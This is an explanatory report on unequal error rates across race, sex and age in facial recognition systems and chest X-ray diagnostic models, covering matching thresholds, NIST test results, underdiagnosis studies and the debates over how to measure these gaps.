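# Unequal Error Rates in Facial Recognition and Medical Imaging AI

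## How face matchers and diagnostic models reach a decision

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces to establish who someone is. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check passports, and police to look for suspects. Medical imaging AI reads X-rays, scans and photographs of skin for signs of disease. Both make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. A false match can lead police to arrest an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases of such arrests in the United States by March 2026, most of them of Black people. In medicine, a sick patient can be sent home untreated because the software misread a scan.

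Facial recognition and medical imaging AI use much the same software. Both pass a picture of a body through a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, and someone compares the result with a cut-off. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes two main network designs for faces, the residual network and the vision transformer. Both were also candidates in *CheXPoT* (2026), a project on computer-written chest X-ray reports.

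### From a face to a match

A face recognition system first finds the face in the picture and aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes for the data at each stage. The system reduces a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values to an aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total), and the network converts that face into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding or template. The system then compares embeddings rather than pictures.

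Training determines what the 512 numbers represent, and none of them corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity. WebFace42M, the largest training set that Kim and colleagues list, has 42 million images of 2 million people. One training method, triplet loss, uses three photographs at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. The embeddings of the matching pair should be closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a fixed margin. When they aren't, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the embeddings of one person's photographs are close together, and those of different people are further apart.

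Most of the best recent face matchers are trained by giving each person in the training set a reference direction in the space of embeddings. Training adjusts the network until each photograph's embedding points closer to the direction of the person it shows than to anyone else's. In ArcFace, a well-known version of this method, the score for the correct person is s·cos(θ + m), where θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and that person's direction, s is a scaling factor and m is the margin. Adding m lowers the correct person's score, so training continues to reduce θ until each person's photographs form a tight cluster.

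The network's training data rarely includes the people whose faces it later processes. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that such a system has no built-in representation of any particular person. It is a general tool for measuring faces.

Face matchers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. With embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. Commercial products convert this score to their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics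 Leaderboard* (2025) warns against treating any of these scores as the probability of a match.

A face matcher reaches a decision by comparing a score with a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold, which Grother (2026) describes in *Face Recognition* as a matter of policy, and the system reports a match for any score at or above it. Almost every system applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. So if pairs of unrelated Nigerian women tend to score higher than pairs of unrelated Polish men, the system will report more false matches between the women.

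### Verification, identification and face analysis

Verification compares two images (1:1) and gives a yes-or-no result, as at a passport gate. Identification searches for one image, the probe, in a stored gallery of N images (1:N). The score threshold determines which candidates a search returns. In an example from Grother, a search produces eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top candidate. With a threshold of zero, the usual setting for a police investigation, it returns all eight for a person to review, and it would return eight even if the suspect had never been in the gallery.

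Searching is harder than verifying because each image in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. For systems that search by making N separate comparisons, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for someone not in the gallery returns a false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. When FMR is very small, this is roughly N times FMR. At one false match per million comparisons, about 1% of such searches through 10,000 people therefore return a false match. A significant minority of search products work differently, so the formula doesn't apply to them and their rates must be measured directly.

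Face analysis guesses an attribute, such as sex or age, from a single image, whereas face recognition compares faces. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that did much to start the public argument, tested programs that guess sex. The programs performed poorly on darker-skinned women, and people have cited the results ever since as evidence about face recognition, which the study did not test. Grother and colleagues rightly criticize this, but they also treat the study as a fair warning that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces.

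### From a scan to a finding

A diagnostic classifier needs only one scan and produces a number for each condition it covers. The network in *CheXPoT*, a DenseNet-121, has 14 outputs for 14 findings on a chest X-ray. Training works by correction, as in face matching, but uses labels instead of identities. Each label is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The program compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. Rare findings are a problem in training because a network can do well on average by never reporting them. The rarest finding in the project's data appeared in 1.58% of cases. The developers used a training formula that gives less weight to easy examples. They also held back a fifth of the images for checking and kept each patient's images on one side of the split.

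The output is often not a probability in the strict sense, though people usually call it one. In *ModaLens* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier scored 92% of the images above 0.5 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, although none of the findings tested appeared in more than 32% of the radiologists' reports.

Developers therefore pick a cut-off for each finding, using different rules. *CheXPoT* took the value with the highest F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) set cut-offs so that the model correctly labels 95% of healthy cases as negative. These rules are all reasonable, but the same scan could be positive under one and negative under another.

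A deeper difference from face recognition is how testers establish the correct answer. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a tester with good records can check, although some people are listed in a database under two identities, which makes a correct match look false. A diagnosis is less clear-cut, and the label a model is tested against may be a program's reading of a doctor's opinion. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) used a program called CheXbert to extract labels from the text of radiologists' reports, then counted every uncertain case as negative.

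New labels from radiologists are scarce. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. With one image per patient, the researchers had radiologists' labels for 500 images and none for the other 64,740. A diagnostic model's error rate measures only how often the model disagrees with labels like these, and if the labels are worse for one group of patients, the error rate can hide this.

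### The error rates

Suppose a tester gives a face recognition system 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 1,000 pairs in which both photographs show the same person. The tester then runs 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery and 1,000 for people who are. Suppose also that a hospital tries a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The results in the table are invented.

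| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of 1:1 comparisons of different people that the system wrongly accepts | 2 of 10,000: 0.02% |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of 1:1 comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects | 5 of 1,000: 0.5% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a candidate above the threshold | 3 of 1,000: 0.3% |
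| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person | 990 of 1,000: 99% |
| Sensitivity | Share of sick patients whom the model flags | 80 of 100: 80% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the model clears | 810 of 900: 90% |
| Underdiagnosis rate | Share of patients with disease whom the model labels as having no finding | 15 of 100: 15% |
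| AUC | Probability that a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one | 3 of 4 pairings: 0.75 |

A false match rate depends on which strangers the tester pairs up. An old man and a young woman are easy to tell apart, so NIST pairs people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. A true positive identification rate (TPIR) means little without the size of the gallery, the length of the candidate list and the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a TPIR of 99.91% for the software behind a British police database. In that test, the correct person was the top candidate in 3,510 of 3,513 searches of about 180,000 images, with no threshold applied. When investigators set the threshold to zero, every search returns candidates, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% for every group and can't be used to compare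 them.

The medical model in the table missed 20 sick patients but labelled only 15 of them "No Finding". For the other five it reported a different abnormality, which might at least have brought them to a doctor's attention. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measures underdiagnosis as the false positive rate of the "No Finding" label, which counts only the 15.

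The AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient scores higher. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to who gets missed. Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, found that a chest X-ray model can rank patients acceptably and still leave many people with rare findings below the cut-off.

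### Ratio and gap

A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups, measured either as a ratio or as a gap in percentage points. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a system makes errors on 2% of male faces and 4% of female faces, and its successor makes errors on 1% and 2%. The ratio is 2 for both systems, but the gap falls from two percentage points to one.

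For anyone adding up harm, the gap between the two error rates matters, not their ratio. Across 10,000 women and 10,000 men, the older system made 200 more errors on the women, and the newer one makes 100 more. If the rates fell to one and two in a billion, hardly anyone would care that one was double the other. The Federation still thinks it is too early to ignore ratios, because most tests use clean portraits. A high ratio on those may persist on grainy surveillance images, where all kinds of errors are common.

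A more mechanical reason is that large searches magnify small differences in false match rates. Suppose the rate is one in a million for one group and one in 10,000 for another, a gap of about a hundredth of a percentage point. If each search covers a gallery of 10,000 people from the same group as the person in the probe image, NIST's formula gives false hits in about 1% of searches for the first group and 63% for the second.

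Ratios also have weaknesses. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) tested two summary measures, one based on differences between groups and one on ratios, on 126 algorithms. A ratio is undefined when a group has zero errors, which becomes more likely as testers divide people into smaller groups. False matches have little effect on the difference-based measure, because operators set thresholds that make them far rarer than false non-matches. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST pointed out in 2022 that an algorithm that is nearly perfect for one group and very good for another can have a worse ratio than one that does badly on everyone.

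In medicine, the ratio between two groups' rates also depends on whether one counts the sick people a model detects or those it misses. If sensitivity is 95% in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio is about 1.06. The model misses 5% and 10% of the sick in those groups, a ratio of 2. The gap is five percentage points either way. It is safest to publish the rate for every group, so that readers can work out whichever comparison they need.

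### Race, ethnicity, skin tone and country of birth

All of these comparisons depend on how people were sorted into groups, which varies between studies. Howard and colleagues note that in the American mugshots NIST uses, a law enforcement officer recorded each person's race. The National Physical Laboratory used self-defined ethnicity. The chest X-ray study that used CheXbert took race from the metadata of an existing hospital dataset and merged the entries into Asian, Black and White.

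NIST has no record of ethnicity for visa and border photographs, so it uses country of birth instead. It includes only countries with little recent migration between continents, which rules out France, Britain and the United States. A false match rate for people born in Nigeria is therefore only indirect evidence about Black Americans, whose ancestry and photographs may both differ.

Skin tone varies widely among people of the same race and is hard to judge from a photograph when the lighting is unknown. Faces differ between populations in structure as well as colour, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it unclear which aspects of appearance account for the unequal error rates.

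The word "Asian" refers to different groups in different tests. In the British police test, it mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, while NIST's East Asian group comes from China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. A low error rate for one group neither confirms nor contradicts a high one for the other.

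## Face recognition error rates by race, sex and age

The best-known figures on bias in face software come from *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that classify faces by sex rather than recognize individuals. The programs did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Two of them misclassified darker-skinned women nearly 35% of the time, according to *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a commentary from the Security Industry Association, a trade body.

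The vendors improved quickly. Microsoft greatly reduced its errors on Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and IBM produced a better program. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini also found improvements when they retested the vendors' programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The cause of the original errors is less clear. Grother and colleagues mention a suspicion that some photographs of dark-skinned people were under-exposed, and IBM concluded that skin type alone had little effect on its program's output.

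No one can calculate a false match rate from these figures, because a sex classifier is trained to put all women in one category, while a face matcher is trained to tell them apart.

### NIST's 2019 test

Grother and colleagues at NIST measured similar differences in face recognition on a much larger scale. They tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three collections consist mostly of good portraits. The border crossing photographs are worse because officers take them in a hurry. The researchers ran each algorithm as the developer had submitted it, without retraining it, and did not try to explain the results.

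The researchers used one threshold for everybody, as nearly all real systems do. Most academic studies had instead compared groups' false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. That method hides any difference in false matches by making the rate equal for every group, and the false non-match rates it produces are not those that people would experience in practice.

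With a single threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

These ratios are so large partly because operators set the threshold far above the typical score for two strangers to keep false matches rare. If strangers' scores in one group follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, about 1 pair in 32,000 will exceed it. If scores in a second group average one standard deviation higher, about 1 pair in 740 will exceed the same threshold, 43 times as many, even though the two groups' scores largely overlap. With a threshold only two standard deviations above the first group's average, the same shift would raise the rate about sevenfold, from 2.3% to 16%. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the ratio will tend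 to be larger at a strict threshold than at a loose one. False non-matches are much more common, so a similar shift changes their rate by a smaller factor.

The main patterns were these:

| Comparison | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Region of birth | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for Eastern Europeans; some countries' rates differ by a factor of 100 | Very low for everyone in good portraits; in border photographs, higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
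| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians, raised for African American and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people in mugshots, with many exceptions |

In the mugshot tests, the algorithms mistook Black Americans for other people more often than they did white Americans, but they were also slightly better at matching two photographs of the same Black person. Both results would follow if the software gave higher scores to all pairs of Black faces, whether they showed one person or two. Grother and colleagues suggest another explanation for the second result. Less time may have passed between the photographs of each Black person, and ageing strongly affects false non-matches,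 in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. In the border photographs, however, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher false non-match rates. The researchers attributed the difference between the mugshot and border results to image quality.

The rate of false matches on East Asian faces depended heavily on who had built the software. Some algorithms from China had low rates on these faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. In 2011, researchers had noticed a similar advantage for faces from the region where an algorithm was developed. This pattern probably reflects the faces in the training data.

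The test also found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for some search algorithms, from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. A search algorithm can use its gallery to correct for differences between groups, which an algorithm comparing only two images cannot do. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested, so an algorithm can have equal false match rates without being less accurate.

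In other searches, false match rates still differ greatly between groups. In 2026, Grother presented results for about 40 search algorithms, each with its threshold set so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. At that setting, one algorithm falsely matched 1 in 16 East Asian women to another East Asian woman, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Among the other algorithms in the same chart, the rate for East Asian women ranged from roughly 40% to less than 0.1%, so the risk of a false match can depend heavily on which algorithm a buyer chooses.

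Age affects missed matches too, especially when a photograph dates from childhood. Grother tested one algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million people. Among people first photographed in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men ten years later. Recognition worked best for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Outside the teenage years, men were easier to recognize than women.

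### The current table

NIST has kept testing since 2019 and publishes a table comparing verification algorithms, *FRTE Demographics*. NIST sorts people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and compares good frontal portraits of different people within each group. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and counts the false matches in every group.

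The table lists the best and worst rates, the ratio between them, and narrower comparisons. To compare East Asia with Eastern Europe, NIST calculates the ratio separately for each of the ten combinations of age and sex, then takes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten ratios). This prevents a difference in age or sex between the two populations from being mistaken for a difference between regions.

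The Federation of American Scientists analysed the table as it stood in March 2025. For the top-performing system, the false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 among West African women over 65. From the unrounded rates, the ratio is 358. Averaged over the ten best systems, the rate for West Africans was about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. Women had about 4.6 times as many false matches as men, and people over 65 about 2.9 times as many as those aged 20 to 35. (The Federation calls the African group West African, while the heading in NIST's table is East Africa.)

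Even the lowest of these rates, 1 in 15,000, is about twice the overall rate of 1 in 33,000. The overall rate can't be an average of these rates, because it is lower than all of them, so NIST presumably sets the threshold on a mix of pairs that are easier to tell apart, many of which differ in age, sex or origin. An operator who relied on the overall rate would underestimate the risk of a false match between two elderly West African women by a factor of more than 600.

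These averages need care because a customer normally runs only one algorithm. Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms for that reason, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Grother's 2026 figures for a single verification algorithm, limited to men aged 20 to 35, are easier to interpret. The algorithm falsely matched pairs of Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons, pairs of Vietnamese men about once in 1,600 and pairs of Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. The Ghanaian rate is about 15 times the Polish rate, and sex and age don't contribute to the difference.

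### Which vendors have narrowed the gap

In 2019, developers had little reason to equalize false match rates across demographic groups, because they mostly entered NIST's tests to lower their false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues announced that NIST would start reporting results in a way that rewarded equal false match rates.

Some companies have since made progress. The Federation of American Scientists started with the 20 best systems in the March 2025 table, which came from 12 companies, and analyzed the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. For each, it calculated the correlation between time and three ratios: West African to Eastern European, female to male, and old to young. All three ratios fell over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing. They rose for SenseTime, and the other four companies had mixed results.

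A correlation measures how steadily a ratio changed, not how much. A company whose ratio fell from 20 to 19 in equal steps would have a perfect correlation of −1. Four versions are also very few for identifying a trend. The Federation treats the result as suggestive, and the safest reading is that some developers can reduce the ratio when they try. Better overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower ratio. At some companies, the gap in percentage points shrank as the software improved, but the ratio stayed the same or grew.

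The trend may also look different under another summary measure. NIST's table lists five measures for each algorithm, including the ratio of the worst error rate to the best and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that the company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

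The gap has persisted since March 2025. The Federation found similar levels of bias in more recent data on somewhat different tasks. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed in NIST's latest verification results but the differences between groups remained.

### Are the ratios misleading?

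The industry's main complaint is that large ratios obscure how low the error rates are. The Security Industry Association cites an algorithm from the 2019 mugshot test with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, so the rate for white men was 0.01%. Only four of 116 algorithms in that test had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

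This argument works well for unlocking phones, where a stranger would need to have the phone and also resemble its owner, but poorly for searches. The association says that small galleries limit false matches, and gives the example of 250 passengers on a flight. If all 250 people in a gallery belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, and the software made 250 separate comparisons, the association's example rates would produce a false match in about 2.5% of searches for white men and 22% of searches for Black women. An operator would probably raise the threshold for searches, but this lowers the false match rate for everybody and may leave the ratio between groups as large as before.

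The demographic mix of the gallery also affects the number of false matches. In a hypothetical example from Grother, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the operator runs 1,000 searches from each group for people who are not in the gallery, the operator can expect 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, so the first group makes up a fifth of the gallery but accounts for 96% of the false matches.

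Noise is unlikely to explain much of the 358-fold ratio. A narrow group such as West African women over 65 contains fewer people, which makes its error rate less certain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. Comparing the worst and best of 50 groups also tends to pick out chance extremes. But if the true rate is 1 in 50, even 10,000 pairs would yield about 200 false matches, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10% or 20%, allowing for the same photographs appearing in several pairs. Multiplying the Federation's broader average ratios for region, sex and age (23, 4.6 and 2.9) gives about 307, so a ratio in the hundreds is about what one would expect for people in the higher-error group on all three.

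Differences in error rates by country of birth are harder to interpret, because countries may also differ in their cameras, lighting and record-keeping. The Security Industry Association cites one of the most accurate algorithms in the 2019 test, which had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis but only 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, whose main ethnic groups are closely related to Somalis. A 14-fold difference between such similar populations suggests that something other than faces was involved. Mislabelled identities, such as one person with two visa records under different names, are a plausible explanation.

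Bad records could well explain the result for Somalia, but not the overall pattern. Duplicate records should mostly produce false matches within one country, since a person who applies twice will usually give the same birthplace. Yet in Grother's 2026 figures, the algorithm falsely matched Ghanaian men with Haitian men about once in 4,600 comparisons. That is about five times the rate between two Polish men, and almost exactly the rate between two Haitian men. Similar faces are the obvious explanation, though these figures can't rule out a contribution from poor lighting of dark skin in both countries' photographs.

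Smaller independent studies that did not use country of birth also found large differences. In one, described by Grother and colleagues, Cavazos and colleagues found about ten times as many false matches among Asian as among white university volunteers. Krishnapriya and colleagues found a similar difference between mugshots of African Americans and white Americans. Several of the algorithms in these studies were old or inaccurate, so we can learn little about current products from the exact ratios.

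The lowest estimate comes from Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company. He told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. The Federation gives no supporting data, and a vendor has an interest in reporting a small difference. Still, the figure may be compatible with NIST's results. Klare's company may have better software than most, or may measure at a looser threshold, where ratios are usually smaller. The populations may also differ. In the mugshot example above, the ratio between Black and white American men was 2.5, which is much closer to Klare's figure than to the ratio of 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans. The regional ratios probably overstate the difference between Black and white Americans, by an uncertain amount that will vary with the algorithm.

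### Good portraits and surveillance images

The Security Industry Association also argued that unequal false match rates don't matter in police investigations, since these searches return a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. It added that American police had used the technology for over a decade without a single known mistaken arrest, a claim that documented wrongful arrests have since refuted. The number of candidates is fixed, but if strangers in one group tend to score higher against each other, a search for someone in that group will tend to return candidates the software rates as more similar to the suspect, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

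Police searches also tend to use much worse images than NIST's demographic tests, which include no surveillance footage. Errors rise quickly as image quality falls. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the false non-match rate of the system that was best at matching mugshots rose from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa portraits. Images from a shop's ceiling camera are harder still to match.

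Poor images cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that images of two different people can get a high similarity score when one of them is only 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches become more common as faces turn away from the camera. An investigator who searches with a blurred image may therefore get a high-scoring match to the wrong person instead of no match.

Poor images may also widen the differences between groups, though the evidence for this is less clear. Krishnapriya and colleagues found smaller differences in their better photographs, and in NIST's 2019 test the higher false non-match rates for people born in Africa and the Caribbean appeared in the border photographs. The case is weaker for false matches, because large differences appear even in excellent portraits. But if poor images raised every group's error rate by the same proportion, the gap in percentage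 points would still widen.

Testing this properly would require many surveillance images of people whose identity, age, sex and origin are known. Governments have millions of passport and visa portraits labelled with these details, but the Federation knows of no large collection of images from difficult settings that is labelled this way.

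## Diagnostic imaging error rates by race, sex, age and skin tone

Hospitals record the age and sex of almost everyone they scan, and some also record race, so researchers can compare diagnostic errors across these groups using routine images from many thousands of patients. Much of the dispute over the field's best-known study concerns how reliable diagnoses are when software extracted them from radiologists' reports.

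### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested whether chest X-ray models wrongly clear sick patients more often in some groups than in others. They used three public collections: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a DenseNet-121 five times on each collection and five times on all three combined, using different random starting points, and averaged the results. They applied one cut-off, the value with the highest F1, to every patient. They had race and insurance data only for Boston patients who had been in intensive care.

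In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups usually had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

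Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, report a gap of 12.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups, defined by race and sex together. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 points, or perhaps twice that after allowing for patients who had several X-rays. So there is a real difference between the groups, at least in how well the models agree with the labels.

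The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models were not simply less accurate for these patients, since random mistakes would have raised both kinds of error. A model that tended to give lower disease scores to everyone in a group, sick or healthy, would produce this pattern.

In the NIH data, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The rate for patients over 80 is based on just 37 images, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its scientists are studying.

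A group with a higher underdiagnosis rate can still get more reliable negative results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are sick, and a model clears 20 of them along with 720 of the 900 healthy ones. Among 1,000 older patients, 500 are sick, and the model clears 50 of them along with 350 of the healthy ones. The model misses 20% of the sick young patients and 10% of the sick older ones, but only 2.7% of the young patients it clears are sick, compared with 12.5% of the older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in their data, where a "No Finding" result was more reliable for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones.

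### The critique and the reply

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not show where the gap came from. The share of people with a clear X-ray differs between groups. In CheXpert, the "No Finding" label applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% of Asian, 15% of white and 21% of Black women under 40. A model trained on these images will tend to give younger women higher "No Finding" scores. With a single cut-off, it will then clear more of both the healthy and the sick young women. Developers can correct this by adjusting the cut-offs or reweighting the training data, because the same shadow on an X-ray still indicates the same disease in every group.

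Their more serious objection is that the labels themselves may be biased. If doctors overlook disease in some groups, X-rays of sick patients in those groups will be labelled "No Finding", and a model trained on them will learn to treat some signs of disease as normal. Reweighting the data can't fix this; someone has to diagnose the images again. The researchers had also drawn their test images at random from the same collections as the training images, so the test labels contained the same mistakes. Testing against those labels could make a biased model look fair or an accurate one look biased. The labels were unreliable even apart from any bias. When radiologists checked the software that labelled CheXpert, its F1 score for "No Finding" was only 0.76.

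In the same journal, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* that researchers should rule out other differences between groups before attributing a gap to race or sex. The journal also published a reply to both critiques. The original paper had already conceded part of the critics' case by warning that its labels came from clinical records and might contain doctors' own biases. It also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease is more common in some groups than in others, because the patients a model wrongly clears are worse off whatever the reason. The critiques concern the causes of the gaps, so they don't refute this argument. Bernhardt and colleagues state that they are not suggesting the models are fair.

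The underdiagnosed groups had fewer false alarms, so bad test labels alone are unlikely to explain the errors. If doctors had missed disease in Black patients and the model had correctly detected it, the test would have counted those detections as false alarms. The two remaining explanations are the groups' different rates of clear X-rays and a model that has learned to repeat doctors' omissions. Both would produce more missed disease and fewer false alarms, so telling them apart would take test images with independent diagnoses.

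### Similar ranking, different errors

Lotfinia and colleagues tested how general the pattern is. They used each of nine publicly available image networks to build 13 chest X-ray models, one per finding, for a total of 117. Each model had a single cut-off, set to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set. They then compared racial groups within the Boston and Stanford hospitals separately.

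None of the 117 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but many showed one in their false alarm rate, the share of X-rays without the finding that the model flagged. In Boston, 107 models had a significant racial difference in this rate, and the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 percentage points. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant difference, and the median gap was 6 points. The models apparently ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the shared cut-off fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

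Among Boston patients under 40, the median model had a false alarm rate of 28% for white patients and 13% for Hispanic patients. The models detected 70% of findings in the white patients and 50% in the Hispanic patients. The Hispanic patients would have had fewer unnecessary follow-ups but more missed disease, much as in the 2021 study. At Stanford, Black patients most often had both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest sensitivity. When the researchers tested all ages together, the differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant at either hospital, perhaps because sensitivity is calculated only from images that show a given finding, and far more images lack it.

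The AUC result is weaker than it sounds because the test can miss real differences. In Boston, the AUC gap typically had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant, even before the researchers corrected for testing many models. The median gap there was 0.060, somewhat above the 0.046 expected by chance. At Stanford, the median gap was 0.034, almost exactly what chance would produce.

The results changed when the hospitals' data were pooled, and 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

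Age complicates the finding about Medicaid in a similar way. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those on Medicaid. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare patients out of their results for this reason, but their remaining groups could still differ in age. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital, most of the differences between insurance groups were no longer significant. The groups in these comparisons were smaller, which makes real differences harder to detect, but the median gap in false alarms, 6.3 points, was also now close to the 5.4 points expected by chance.

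The only recurring difference in AUC between men and women was in PadChest, a Spanish collection, where seven of the nine models for an enlarged heart had AUCs 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. The other four collections had no significant difference in AUC by sex, though false alarm rates often differed. Age was the exception to the general pattern, as 64 of the 117 models also differed significantly in AUC between age groups.

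The same researchers also showed that studies can report racial gaps that don't exist if they treat every image as independent. One patient may have many X-rays, which tend to produce similar errors, so 1,000 images may contain far less information than 1,000 patients would. The researchers randomly shuffled the race labels among patients, which removes any real difference between races, and then tested for a gap in false alarms. When they treated every image as independent, 52% of the tests were significant, compared with the expected 5% when they resampled whole patients.

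### Foundation models and radiologists

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested one alongside a conventional model on 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients. The researchers set each cut-off to produce false positives in 20% of negative cases overall, and scored each group by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026), the score for women on "No Finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below the average across groups, and the score for Black patients on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, was 10.7% to 11.6% below it.

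This score partly offsets extra detections against extra false alarms, so it is less sensitive than either rate alone to a simple shift in the model's outputs. The result is therefore somewhat at odds with the lack of any racial difference in AUC at the same hospital. However, the two measures differ, and the score still depends on the cut-off.

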